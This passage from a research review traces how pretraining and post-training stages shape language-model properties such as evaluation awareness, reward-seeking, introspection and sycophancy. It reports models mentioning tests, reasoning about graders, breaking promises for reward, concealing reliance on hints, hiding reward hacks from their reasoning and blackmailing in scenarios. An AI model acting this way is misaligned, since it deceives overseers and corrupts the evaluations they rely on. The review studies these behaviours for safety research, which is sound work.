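A model trained to imitate responses like these will start mentioning tests whether or not it has worked out anything about its own situation. The behavior that appears to begin at SFT is therefore at least partly copied from R1. Its onset shows when Olmo 3 learned to make such remarks, but whatever led R1 to make them happened in another company's training run. The same could be true of any property that is common in the model that writes the SFT examples, so it is worth searching the examples for a property before concluding from a jump at SFT that the new model developed it independently.

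Copying and real recognition can occur together. A model trained on thousands of such remarks, each attached to a suspicious-looking request, may learn which kinds of requests they fit. Repeating SFT with the remarks removed from the examples would show how much of the rise depends on them.

The fall at DPO is harder to explain, because DPO trains on the contrast within each pair, and the preferred responses mention testing five times as often as the rejected ones. If the two responses to a prompt were independent, about 8% of pairs would favour mentioning a test, 1.5% would favour not mentioning one, and the other 90% or so would be neutral. On that basis, the rate should have risen. Bharadwaj and Kirk suggest that it fell because the rate in the preferred responses, about 8%, is well below the 21% in the SFT data, so the model was learning from many preferred responses without such remarks.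 This would make sense if DPO trained the model to imitate the preferred responses, but its objective rewards only the gap between preferred and rejected. Some other difference in the neutral pairs, such as more direct reasoning, may have made the remarks less common as a side effect. Nobody has tested either explanation.

Copying can't explain the rise during RLVR, because the model learns from its own responses at this stage. Selection could explain it if responses that mention a test tend to score higher, but outsiders can't check this because the Olmo developers did not release the responses.

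It is much less certain when the model starts to act on the thought that it is being tested than when it starts to mention it. Earlier work by the interpretability company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute found that models refused harmful requests 3 to 18 percentage points more often in responses that mentioned a test than in others. Part of that gap arises because the most blatant requests prompt both refusals and suspicion of a test. Bharadwaj and Kirk removed this effect by comparing responses to the same Fortress prompt with and without the remark. The remaining gap varied a lot between checkpoints. It showed no clear trend during SFT and seemed to grow over RLVR.

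### The internal signal and the choice of judge

At both sizes of Olmo 3, the probe that Heidari and colleagues had found to work on the base model performed better after SFT and then stayed about the same. To look for evaluation awareness in the models' writing, they collected 3,000 responses per model to prompts from MASK, an honesty benchmark that pressures the model to say something false. In one example, the model is a shop manager whose boss wants the real reason for a closure kept quiet. A judge scored each response 0 for no awareness of evaluation, 1 for a weak or ambiguous sign, 2 for explicit awareness, and 3 if the model also adapted its answer because of that awareness.

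| Olmo 3 | Stage | Responses scored 1 or more (of 3,000) | Scored 2 or 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Base | 15 | 10 |
| 7B | SFT | 112 | 5 |
| 7B | DPO | 75 | 7 |
| 7B | Think | 97 | 6 |
| 32B | Base | 27 | 16 |
| 32B | SFT | 101 | 2 |
| 32B | DPO | 115 | 4 |
| 32B | Think | 183 | 4 |

If any sign of situational awareness counts, the big increase comes at SFT. However, that increase consists entirely of weak or ambiguous cases, and explicit awareness was rarer after SFT than before it at both sizes. The numbers in the last column are too small to support strong conclusions, but a threshold on explicit awareness would not place the onset at SFT. The base model also answered directly, while the later models reasoned first and so had more text in which to make a passing remark.

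Bharadwaj and Kirk found a sharp drop at DPO in the 32B model. Here the 7B count fell, but the 32B count went from 101 to 115, a change about as large as chance would produce and so better read as no change. The two studies probably differ on the 32B model because they used different prompts. The DPO data include thousands of safety prompts similar to the harmful requests that Bharadwaj and Kirk used, so DPO trained the model directly on how to reason about such requests. The MASK prompts involve different situations, such as pressure to mislead a customer. The ambiguous remarks on MASK are also often about the user, as when a reporter repeats a question and the model wonders whether the reporter is testing its consistency. Such a remark gets a score of 1 even if the model has no idea that it is in a benchmark.

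The studies' results do agree on RLVR in the 32B model. The count rose from 115 to 183, a factor of 1.6, which is close to the average rise Bharadwaj and Kirk measured with different prompts and a different judge.

The judge's instructions can change the results substantially. Heidari and colleagues rescored the same responses with the same judge model but a looser rubric, which asked only for a number from 0 to 100 for how strongly the response showed evaluation awareness, with no definitions for the values in between. The post-trained Olmo models scored above zero on 57% to 67% of responses, compared with 3% to 6% under the stricter rubric, and agreement between the two sets of scores was barely better than chance. The researchers then read 80 responses that had scored high under the looser rubric and zero under the stricter one. Only four explicitly referred to evaluation, and most of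 the others just discussed the assigned role or the instructions. The looser scores also fell at DPO in both sizes, so changing the rubric alone reversed the direction of the result for the 32B model.

The probe also failed to predict remarks about testing in models other than Olmo 3 7B. The rank correlation between probe score and judge score stayed below 0.19 at every layer of all six models, and in four of them a random direction did at least as well. Steering with the probe's direction worked at every stage of Olmo 3. In the 7B model, its effect grew with each stage. In the 32B model, the effect was strongest at Base, but even there it was smaller than the 7B model's lowest peak across stages. The results from the two sizes therefore conflict on how post-training affects this latent capability.

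### Reasoning about graders in o3

Olmo 3's SFT examples make it hard to tell how a model comes to suspect a test by itself. OpenAI's o3 provides clearer evidence on reinforcement learning. In March 2026, OpenAI described a period of capabilities training that o3 underwent before any safety training, during which it was tested on alignment scenarios developed with Apollo Research. The share of responses to these scenarios that mentioned being in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this part of training contained no alignment scenarios. On difficult engineering tasks, the share stayed at zero. The model was responding to something in the alignment scenarios, since a habit of mentioning tests regardless of the task would have appeared in both settings.

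A broader kind of reasoning did increase on both. OpenAI uses the term *metagaming* for reasoning about rewards, graders or oversight that the scenario doesn't mention, whether or not the model thinks it is being tested. The term comes from tabletop games, where it describes a player using knowledge from outside the story. By the end of this stretch, o3's reasoning often mixed up training and evaluation so much that the researchers found it hard to tell which one the model believed it was in. Dating the onset of situational awareness with a narrow measure of evaluation awareness would therefore miss much of this increase.

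In one scenario, where the model has to decide whether to falsify a log, metagaming rose steadily while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning is unlikely to explain the increase there. Incentives also affected how often the model mentioned evaluation. In another scenario, where the model learns that a high score on a quiz will block its deployment, these mentions increased over training. They did not increase when the researchers changed the scenario so that a low score would block deployment.

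OpenAI reports the same trend in more recent training runs. Its published curves start low, at 2%, partway through o3's development, and rise during reinforcement learning. They are a limited guide to onset because OpenAI has not published tests of the base model or other stages before that point. The evidence also shows little link between this rise and behaviour. The rate of misaligned actions fluctuated over the same period with no significant net change, and remarks about oversight accompanied both good and bad behaviour.

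### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model may tailor its work to a grader without saying so. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures reward-seeking by how much a model's choices change when its beliefs about the grader change.

The researchers planted the belief about the grader's preference through fine-tuning rather than in the prompt, because a capable model may recognise a prompted setup as a test. This makes the experiment an application of out-of-context reasoning. They wrote thousands of artificial documents, such as news articles, memos and training manuals, and trained two copies of the same checkpoint on opposite versions. In one version, the grader rewards a coding style *f* and users prefer the alternative, while the other version swaps these preferences. The documents describe what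 each party prefers but never show an AI acting on it, so the model has no examples of that behaviour to imitate.

The opposing party is there for a reason. In early trials with documents about a single party, models tended to assume that everyone else wanted the same thing, and a model that wanted to please users would follow the grader's taste simply as a clue to theirs. With the two in conflict, the model has to side with one. If *R*₁ is the rate of *f* when the grader wants it and *R*₂ the rate when the grader wants the opposite, the measure is

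logit(*R*₁) − logit(*R*₂), where logit(*R*) = log(*R* / (1 − *R*))

A positive value means that the model sides with the grader. Using log-odds keeps the measure sensitive when a rate is close to 0 or 1. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one the user and one OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the measure correctly identified each one.

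They then applied it to checkpoints from the capabilities-focused part of o3's reinforcement learning. The coding styles were deliberately trivial, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the tendency to side with the grader rose during training, though the amount varied by evaluation. Choices between two parties other than the grader changed comparatively little. This control matters because a later checkpoint might simply be better at absorbing facts from documents, which would make its choices more sensitive to any planted preference.

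In another test with higher stakes, the model promises a supervisor to be honest and can then finish its task only by breaking the promise. One set of documents describes a grader that rewards finishing the task and leadership that wants honesty, and the other set describes the reverse.

| o3 checkpoint | Promise broken, grader rewards completion | Promise broken, grader rewards honesty | Difference in log-odds |
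|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The belief about the grader multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and by almost 70 at the late one. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate of broken promises well below its level before fine-tuning, perhaps because both contain so much about honesty. This makes the two rows somewhat harder to compare, but the effect at the late checkpoint is large enough that it is hard to dismiss.

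Two checkpoints can't establish an onset, and reward-seeking was already measurable at the earlier one. The method does add a way to date changes that doesn't depend on what the model writes. On the researchers' tests of reward-seeking, the two o3 checkpoints reasoned openly about graders in 30% to 32% of responses, so counting those remarks would have suggested that almost nothing had changed.

The result also differs from vigji's finding that RLVR did not turn Olmo 3 into a reward-seeker. The two findings are compatible because Olmo 3's reinforcement learning was far smaller than o3's and followed SFT on another model's reasoning. Together, they mean that the rise in Olmo 3's remarks about testing during RLVR does not prove that its motives changed in the same way.

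### Why silence is weak evidence

When a model stops mentioning tests, it may have stopped noticing them, stopped treating them as relevant, or only stopped writing about them. This problem arises with o3, for which OpenAI compared metagaming at the end of capabilities training with metagaming in the deployed model, which had since been through safety training.

| Scenario | Metagaming before | Metagaming in deployed o3 |
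|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding task | 62.1% | 58.3% |
| Falsifying a log | 54.9% | 2.7% |
| Quiz where a high score blocks deployment | 23.5% | 54.5% |

In the log scenario, misaligned actions also fell, from 95.2% to 0.7%. This could mean that the model now acts well for good reasons, or that it still reasons about oversight but has learned to leave this out of its stated reasoning. OpenAI says it cannot yet tell which. In the quiz scenario, both measures rose, and misaligned actions went from 1.7% to 10.8%.

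Unexpected vocabulary can also make a property hard to detect. During training, o3 increasingly used words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for whatever might be grading or observing it, and the researchers noticed this only through extensive manual reading. A search for "test" or "evaluation" would have missed these remarks, so the estimated onset would have been too late.

Some situational awareness does not appear in a model's written output. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's findings on Claude Opus 4.8, where a monitor of internal activity found signs of grader awareness in around 5% of sampled training episodes, although neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, unspoken reasoning about graders increased over training, and steering against the model's representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward. The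 steering result is stronger evidence than a probe reading because it shows that the model was using the representation.

During one small training run at Google, a model's written reasoning became a less reliable record of what the model did. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how a penalty meant for the model's shortcuts was also applied by mistake to its reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, which did not feed into any released model, signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions increased by 26%, while words connected with hacking became 61% less frequent in its reasoning. The share of hacks that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

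Suppose there were 100 hacks at the start and the number grew by the same 26%. The model would have mentioned 89 of the 100 hacks at the start and about 80 of the 126 at the end. A researcher who counted only the mentioned hacks would have seen hacking fall by 10%, even though unmentioned hacks rose from 11 to 46. In a comparable run without any pressure on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks at about the same rate, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

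The accident concerned shortcuts, and nobody has shown the same effect for remarks about testing. But the mechanism doesn't depend on the topic, and developers can apply such pressure without intending to. DPO on Olmo 3 acts on whole responses, including the reasoning, so the drop in remarks that Bharadwaj and Kirk saw at that stage may reflect a change only in what the model writes, not in how often it recognises tests. The probe results give this reading modest support. Between SFT and DPO, the internal direction that separates test prompts from ordinary ones hardly moved, and it separated them about as well afterwards. The support is no stronger because the probe is a poor predictor of what the model will write.

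The method used on o3 could settle this more directly, and Højmark and colleagues suggest extending it to other dispositions that evaluation awareness makes hard to measure. Researchers could train one copy of each checkpoint, SFT and DPO, on documents that describe a certain style of request as typical of safety tests, and another copy on documents that describe it as typical of real users. They could then compare how often the two copies refuse such requests. If the difference were as large after DPO as before, the model would still be acting on its beliefs about testing, even if it rarely mentioned them.

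## Properties compared before and after each stage of post-training

Few checkpoints from within post-training are public, so researchers often run the same test on the base, SFT, DPO and RLVR models and attribute a change in score between consecutive models to the training stage that separates them.

Comparing a property before and after a stage can only link a change to the stage as a whole. Each stage changes both the data and the algorithm, so a jump after DPO could come from the DPO objective, the topics of the preference pairs, or the models that wrote the responses. It could also depend on the earlier SFT. To separate these causes, researchers have to rerun the stage with one factor changed.

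Prompt format also complicates the comparison, because post-trained models normally use a chat template and base models don't. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked models whether a person or an AI had written a German text. The score, *d*′, is 0 at chance and negative if the model's preferences are reversed. On textbook summaries, the base model of Gemma 3 12B scored 1.64 with a plain-text prompt, and the final model scored 0.27 with its chat template. But the final model scored 0.68 with the base model's plain prompt, so about 30% of the apparent decline came from the change of format. Using the same plain prompt for both models is also imperfect, because it is unusual input for a chat model. With that prompt, Olmo 3 7B Think gave only about 30% of its probability to the two permitted answers on the same summaries.

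### Noticing an injected concept

The most detailed example of a stage comparison concerns introspection, a model's ability to report on its own internal states. The usual test comes from *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026). Lindsey computed a vector for a concept such as bread by recording a model's activations for "Tell me about bread" and subtracting the average activations for other words. In the test prompt, the experimenter tells the model that a researcher may inject a "thought" into its activations and asks whether it detects one. The experimenter adds the vector on some trials and adds nothing on others.

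Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and correctly named an injected concept about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, neither claimed to detect one. The base models Lindsey tested had fairly high false-alarm rates, and none correctly detected injected concepts at a higher rate than it raised false alarms. Lindsey also tested variants of the Claude models that had the same base model as the released version but different post-training, meant to minimise refusals. Some of these also had many false alarms, so post-training can change the result even when pretraining is the same.

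*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar et al., 2026) repeated the test on open models with 500 concepts. The base model of Gemma 3 27B reported detecting a thought in about 40% of trials with an injection and 42% of trials without one. For the instruct version, the rates were 38% with an injection and 0% without. Post-training therefore removed the false alarms and left the hit rate almost unchanged. If it had only made the model less likely to say yes, the hit rate would have fallen too, so the instruct model's answer must depend on the injection in a way that the base model's does not.

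Olmo 3.1 32B was tested after each stage of its chat version's training, which is separate from the Think version's, to find which stage gave it the ability to detect injected thoughts. The base and SFT models both had many false alarms. The DPO model was the first with almost no false alarms and a moderate hit rate. The hit rate minus the false-alarm rate was −11.5 percentage points after SFT and +9.8 after DPO. The negative difference means the SFT model claimed to detect a thought less often when one had been injected than when none had. This may be partly because the judge counted garbled answers as misses, and a strong injection can garble a model's output.

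### Which part of DPO matters

For a pair of responses in DPO, let *g* be the log-probability of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one, and let *g*₀ be the same gap in the model before DPO, known as the reference model. The loss is

−log σ(*β*(*g* − *g*₀))

where σ is the logistic function and *β* controls how soon the loss stops rewarding a wider gap.

Macar and colleagues retrained the Olmo SFT checkpoint with LoRA on 5,000 random pairs from Olmo's DPO data, changing one part of the method at a time.

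| Training | Hits minus false alarms (points) |
|---|---|
| None (SFT checkpoint) | −11.5 |
| Standard DPO | +14.4 |
| Another contrastive loss | +14.3 |
| DPO without a reference model | +12.8 |
| DPO with preferences assigned at random | +0.6 |
| SFT on the preferred responses | −13.5 |
| SFT on the rejected responses | −16.2 |
| DPO with every preference reversed | −21.8 |
| Standard DPO on the base model, skipping SFT | +8.4 |

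Standard DPO and SFT on the preferred responses use the same preferred text, so the difference between their rows comes from the contrast with the rejected responses, not from exposure to better answers. This is much stronger evidence than comparing released checkpoints, because it separates the algorithm from the data. DPO also works without SFT, although less well.

In the random-preference row, the model can't learn from the labels which kind of response is better, yet its score still rose from −11.5 to about zero, nearly half of the total gain from standard DPO. So some of the improvement seems to come from training on pairs regardless of how they are labeled, and the rest from consistent preferences.

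The topic of the pairs mattered less. Removing any one subject from the data left the score between +8.3 and +14.2. Training on multilingual pairs alone gave +14.9, maths pairs alone +7.8, and safety pairs alone +3.8, which is barely distinguishable from zero. Raising *β* from 0.1 to 0.5 eliminated the effect.

### Is the ability new?

Macar and colleagues conclude that introspective detection is absent from base models and emerges in post-training. They support this by tracing how the instruct version of Gemma 3 27B produces its answer. Using transcoders, which approximate part of each layer with a set of separate features, they found "gate" features in later layers that push the model towards answering "No" and are most active when nothing has been injected. In earlier layers, a very large number of "evidence carrier" features each respond weakly to certain injected directions and together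 suppress the gates. Resetting the gates to their no-injection values lowered the hit rate from 39.5% to 10.1%.

In the base model, the strongest gate feature responded much less to injections, and two other gates lacked the characteristic response altogether. Interventions on individual layers also found no component that mattered for detection. This last result is weaker than it sounds because the base model doesn't distinguish injections from ordinary trials, so there was no successful detection to disrupt. The gate measurements don't have that problem, but Macar and colleagues chose those features for their importance in the instruct model, and the base model might use others.

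The small amount of training needed, however, suggests that the model had most of the internal structure before post-training but couldn't yet use it to answer the question. Training on 5,000 pairs in batches of eight takes 625 updates, and it's hard to see how so few updates on maths or multilingual text could build a detector for unusual activations from nothing. More plausibly, pretraining produces a network whose activations already register the disturbance, and preference training adds a default "No" that the disturbance can override.

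Gemma fits this account less well. DPO on its base model with a similar number of pairs reached at most +4.6 points, compared with +38.2 for the official instruct model. Google's full recipe must include something the short training run lacks, and Macar and colleagues say they have not identified what causes the shift.

Light training on the task itself would be a better test. In the instruct model, a single vector was trained to make the model report injections correctly when added to the activations at one layer. It raised the hit rate by 75 points on 100 concepts not used in its training, without adding false alarms. If a vector trained the same way worked in the base model, detection would count as a latent capability from pretraining. Repeating the test on a series of pretraining checkpoints could then show when the capability appeared.

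Post-training also hides part of a model's ability to notice injected thoughts. When Macar and colleagues removed the activation direction that drives refusals, the hit rate at a weaker injection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. Training models to affirm that they have something like internal states had a similar effect. An assistant that has learned to deny having thoughts will tend to deny noticing an injected one, so the hit rate after each stage depends on both what the model can detect and how readily it reports it.

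### What the injection test measures

An injection could make a model say "Yes" to any question. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) tests this in Llama 3.1 8B by comparing the effect on "Did you detect an injected thought?" with the effect on unrelated questions such as "Can humans breathe underwater?" It finds that a general shift towards "Yes" explains the whole effect on the first question. Lindsey ran a similar control on Claude Opus 4.1 and found no such shift, so the result varies between models. Such a shift could also explain the result at DPO, because a model that reliably answers "No" without an injection would show hits and no false alarms if injections pushed it towards "Yes". Asking unrelated questions under injection at every Olmo stage would check for this.

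A test without yes-or-no answers avoids the problem. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) injected a concept at one of ten labelled words in the prompt, or nowhere, and asked the model to name the place or answer "none". They read the answer from the model's probabilities, without a judge. Average accuracy on the injected trials was 54% for Qwen3 4B, 44% for Llama 3.1 8B and 66% for Gemma 3 12B, against 10% for guessing among the positions. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers had selected the concepts that the models located best. Even so, the instruct version of Llama 3.1 8B can often locate an injection, which a general push towards "Yes" could not explain.

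Zou and colleagues also found that, in each model, a group of attention heads in the middle layers affects whether the model reports any position, and one or two heads in a later layer affect which position it reports. They tested only instruction-tuned models. Giving the same task to base and SFT models, without the option of "none", would help to determine what DPO adds. If those models could already locate the injection, the ability to detect it would have developed before DPO, and DPO would have taught them when to report it.

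Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that the models detect that something is unusual, without representing the cause as a change to their own internal state. They added trials in which the prompt alone pushes the model towards a concept. Four open models often mistook these for injections, even when the instructions explained the difference. If they are right, the stage comparison would show when models gain the ability to report an anomaly, which is a more modest property than introspection.

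### Sycophancy and misleading cues

Sycophancy changes most during SFT. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven kinds of misleading cue on multiple-choice questions. In one, the user says "I think the answer is C". In others, the prompt includes an irrelevant argument for a wrong option, examples with wrong labels or a fake earlier answer from the assistant. A model "flips" if it answers correctly without the cue but switches to the suggested wrong answer when the cue is added.

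| Model family | Flips, base model | Flips, instruct model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | About 5,950 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62 | About 5,220 |
| Mistral 7B | 95 | About 5,630 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 280 | About 7,150 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5,580 | About 3,680 |

These counts exaggerate the contrast somewhat, because a model can flip only on questions it would otherwise get right, and base models may get fewer right. For OLMo 2, which has public checkpoints after each stage, Gupta and colleagues calculated the flip rate among questions the model could answer. It still rose from 5.3% in the base model to 57.7% after SFT.

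Qwen is the exception, possibly because of its pretraining data. Its developers used earlier instruct models to filter that data and to write some of it, so the base model could have picked up an assistant's habits before any post-training of its own. Nobody has tested this explanation.

Gupta and colleagues then looked for an internal structure behind the flips. In each instruct model, they averaged the activations for questions where the model flipped and subtracted the average for questions where it resisted. The resulting direction predicted flips on datasets they hadn't used to find it, with an average AUROC between 0.69 and 0.82. Subtracting it from the activations corrected 7% to 20% of the errors, compared with under 5% for a random direction.

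Most base models flip too rarely for this method. The researchers therefore tested whether the base model's activations on the same prompts could predict the questions on which the *instruct* model would flip. Those questions might just be harder, so the researchers repeated the test without the cues and subtracted the result. The remaining AUROC advantage was small, at 0.01 to 0.09 in the four families other than Qwen. The base and instruct directions were also nearly unrelated, with cosine similarities of 0.04 to 0.10. Even in Qwen, the similarity was only 0.19.

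Base models may still represent the cues despite the weak signal. The test measures whether a base model's activations predict another model's mistakes, and a base model could represent a user's suggestion clearly without containing that information. The signal was much stronger for explicit suggestions (0.17) than for the other cues (0.03 on average), and Moskvoretskii and colleagues found a direction for sycophantic characters after 12.6 billion tokens of Olmo 3's pretraining. Both results make sense if pretraining teaches a model to recognize flattery and post-training determines how readily the assistant gives in.

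In OLMo 2, the direction was almost fully developed after SFT. Its AUROC was 0.755 then and 0.759 in the final model, and the directions at the two stages had a similarity of 0.83. These results apply to single-letter answers. In a pilot where models reasoned before answering, the direction found was much weaker and largely unrelated to the single-letter one.

### Following a hint and hiding it

Researchers can also check whether a model's reasoning discloses that it followed a hint. Dhoot, in a LessWrong post, compared the four stages of Olmo 3 by placing a wrong answer in a block of metadata before each question. The test used 100 exam questions that the base model could usually answer, with 20 responses to each. A judge model recorded whether each response gave the planted answer and, if so, whether its reasoning concealed the hint's influence.

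The base model followed the hint in about one response in ten, and its measured rate of concealment was the highest of any stage. Dhoot's reading of the responses shows that this rate reflects their format, so it is not evidence that concealment began in pretraining. In 85% of the responses counted as concealment, the model rambled for tens of thousands of characters, often repeating the question, and never engaged with the metadata. In another 9%, it answered first and wrote its reasoning afterwards, and in 6% it wrote no reasoning. A response can hide its reliance on a hint only if it contains reasoning that led to the answer, so these cases should not count.

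SFT nearly doubled the rate at which the model followed the hint, in line with the rise in sycophancy at the same stage of OLMo 2. The model also concealed the hint least often at this stage, in 43% of the cases where it followed it. In about half of these responses, it worked out the correct answer, noted that the metadata gave a different one, and then chose the metadata's answer.

After DPO, the model followed hints slightly less often, but it concealed them more than half the time. It often altered a constant or dropped a minus sign so that its working led to the planted answer, or reinterpreted the question to justify that answer. After RLVR, it followed hints even less often but concealed them at about the same rate. A smaller test on different questions showed a similar pattern.

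This percentage can rise without more responses concealing the hint. If DPO mainly taught the model to reject hints it would otherwise have followed openly, concealment would make up a larger share of the remaining cases. The figure would rise from 43% to 50% if the model followed the hint 14% less often and the whole drop came from open cases. The altered calculations suggest a real change in how the model reasons, but reporting concealed responses as a share of *all* responses would make this clearer. The results also come from one model and one kind of hint.

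### Changes in how a model uses what it represents

A score can fall after post-training even though the model still has the relevant information. Laubrock examined this by comparing each model's answers with linear probes of its activations. The probes separated human from AI writing well in every model and collection of texts, but the models' own answers about who wrote a text were often near chance or systematically wrong. Simple word counts did as well as the probes, so their accuracy isn't evidence that the models had a concept of AI authorship.

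On the same plain prompt, post-training lowered *d*′ by an average of 0.34 across six model families. Starting from chance, a drop of that size would lower the AUROC from 0.50 to about 0.41. In OLMo 2 and Apertus, most of the decline came at SFT. On textbook summaries, for example, OLMo 2's *d*′ fell from −0.12 to −0.50 at SFT and ended at −0.44. But on one set of texts, the chat version of Olmo 3 declined only at DPO.

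To find where in the network this happened, Laubrock copied activations from one checkpoint into another while both processed the same prompt. From the middle layers onwards, copying the activations at the question after the text transferred the change, but copying those at the text itself did not. SFT had mainly changed how the model used the text to form an answer. In one of the two models, the representation of the text in earlier layers also contributed to the change.

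Post-training improved the models' answers about negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China". Probes could distinguish true statements from false ones almost perfectly in every model, but several base models failed to use this information when answering. A researcher who tested only the answers would conclude that these models learned about negation in post-training, although the information was already present in the base models.

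Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, both with and without 1,994 correctly labelled judgements about who wrote a news article. The extra examples improved the model's answers on newspaper articles and textbook summaries but made them systematically wrong on chat messages, where the features that mark AI writing are different. About 2,000 such examples can therefore determine whether a model's answers agree with its internal representation on a given kind of text.

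### Gemini models with only SFT

*SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026), by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, compares versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash given only SFT with the production models, which also went through later stages such as reinforcement learning. The team could make this comparison because it had access to the pretrained versions of these frontier models, which outsiders lack. The tests covered alignment dilemmas, awareness of evaluation, refusals of harmful and harmless requests, and cheating on a coding task. The team also compared the models' responses to 50,000 anonymised prompts from real users.

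The two sets of models scored very similarly throughout. This surprised the team, who concluded that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties come from pretraining and SFT together. The design is better for this purpose than comparing released checkpoints because it directly tests whether the later stages are needed to produce the properties.

The result doesn't separate the effects of SFT from those of pretraining. One reader pointed out that this would require scores for the pretrained models without SFT. Other readers asked whether the SFT data and settings exactly matched those used in production, and whether "SFT" included training on the outputs of a model with a special system prompt. Another suggested that Google's reinforcement learning may do little for safety. The Google DeepMind team warns against extending the result to other model families or to future versions of Gemini.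 OpenAI's o3 supports that caution, since its mentions of being tested rose tenfold during reinforcement learning.

### The source of the SFT responses

A follow-up found that the effect of SFT depends heavily on which model wrote the example responses, as with the remarks about testing that Olmo 3 copied from DeepSeek R1. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (2026) examines three traits of Gemini after SFT: blackmail in a contrived scenario, refusal to believe that the year is 2026, and expressions of distress when a user repeatedly tells the model it is wrong.

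The team trained the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from Olmo's SFT data, with responses from Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5, GLM 5.1 or the original Olmo dataset. The stage, algorithm, base model and prompts were the same for every set of responses. Blackmail and confusion about the date persisted with Gemini's responses but largely disappeared with Olmo's. With responses from Kimi or GLM, the rates were broadly similar to those of the model that wrote them. Distress fell when the team switched from Gemini's usual prompts to Olmo's, but it hardly depended on the source of the responses.

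The earlier comparison can't rule out reinforcement learning as the original source of a trait, because the model that wrote the SFT examples may have acquired the trait that way.

The follow-up also shows why deleting suspect examples may not prevent a trait. About 7% of the prompts had responses that mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's responses to those prompts with Olmo's removed the confusion about the year, but deleting the examples had almost no effect. The same was true of blackmail when the team replaced or deleted responses to the 5% of prompts that involved role-play. After the deletions, the model still generalised from Gemini's remaining responses, whereas the replacements gave it different behaviour to learn.

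## Experiments that change what pretraining contains

A checkpoint series shows when a property appears, but not whether the finished assistant would have lacked it if the model had been trained on different text. To find out, researchers can pretrain models that differ only in part of their data, then give them identical post-training. The Google DeepMind team similarly replaced Gemini's SFT responses and retrained, but replacing pretraining text costs much more. If the base models differ by more than chance variation between runs, the data caused the difference. If the assistants still differ after post-training, pretraining helped to cause a property of the finished model. Wang and Murfet used this logic in their reweighting experiments on induction heads in a very small model.

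Adding text to the pretraining data tests whether it can change a model's behavior, while removing text that was already there tests whether it contributes in a normal training run. For example, extra stories about deceitful AIs might make a model deceitful even if the ordinary web contains too few of them to have that effect.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that experiments on pretraining data can be expensive, error-prone and slow to give results. Most of the evidence therefore comes from small models, with one training run for each version of the data.

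### Text about well-behaved and badly behaved AI

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested an idea called self-fulfilling misalignment. If the AI systems described in a model's training data mostly deceive people and seize power, the model may learn to predict such behaviour from an AI and then produce it when a prompt casts it as one. The persona selection model makes a similar prediction.

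One study compared four models with 6.9 billion weights, each trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. The first had the ordinary data. For the second, a keyword filter removed most text about AI, about 9% of the pretraining data, and other documents from the same collection replaced it. The other two had the ordinary data plus about 1% of artificial documents, such as news articles, lecture transcripts and film plots. These documents showed AIs in high-stakes situations behaving well for one model and badly for the other.

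The test had 4,174 questions with two options each. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. The misalignment rate is how often the model picks the bad option. Tice and colleagues based the artificial documents on 2,671 of the questions, with about 2,800 documents of each kind per question. The other 1,503 questions had no matching documents.

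All the models then went through the same SFT and DPO, based on Olmo 3's recipe, without reinforcement learning. The table gives misalignment rates on the questions that had matching documents. The last column shows the rates with the system prompt "You are an AI assistant", which is closest to the wording of the base-model test.

| Pretraining data | Base model | After SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|
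| Ordinary | 44.7% | 41.0% |
| Text about AI removed | 30.9% | 31.4% |
| Good AI behaviour added throughout | 9.2% | 12.4% |
| Good behaviour added in midtraining only | 6.0% | 20.2% |
| Good behaviour added after midtraining | 0.9% | 14.4% |
| Bad AI behaviour added throughout | 50.8% | 26.8% |
| Bad behaviour added in midtraining only | 67.2% | 46.8% |
| Bad behaviour added after midtraining | 73.5% | 47.5% |

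Adding documents about well-behaved AI throughout pretraining lowered the base model's rate by 35.5 points, and most of that gap remained after post-training. It was then 28.6 points, about 80% as large, or 21.7 points, about 61% as large, with no system prompt. On the questions without matching documents, the base model's rate fell from 39.6% to 5.9%, so it had learned more than the answers to particular questions.

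Removing text about AI is the better test of what ordinary pretraining does. It lowered the base model's rate by 13.8 points, but the difference after post-training was 9.6 points with the "AI assistant" prompt and only 4.1 without a system prompt. Ordinary text about AI therefore seems to contribute to the base model's answers, with a smaller and less certain effect on the assistant's. The filter removed many technical and military documents along with stories about rogue machines, so the comparison can't show which kind of text mattered.

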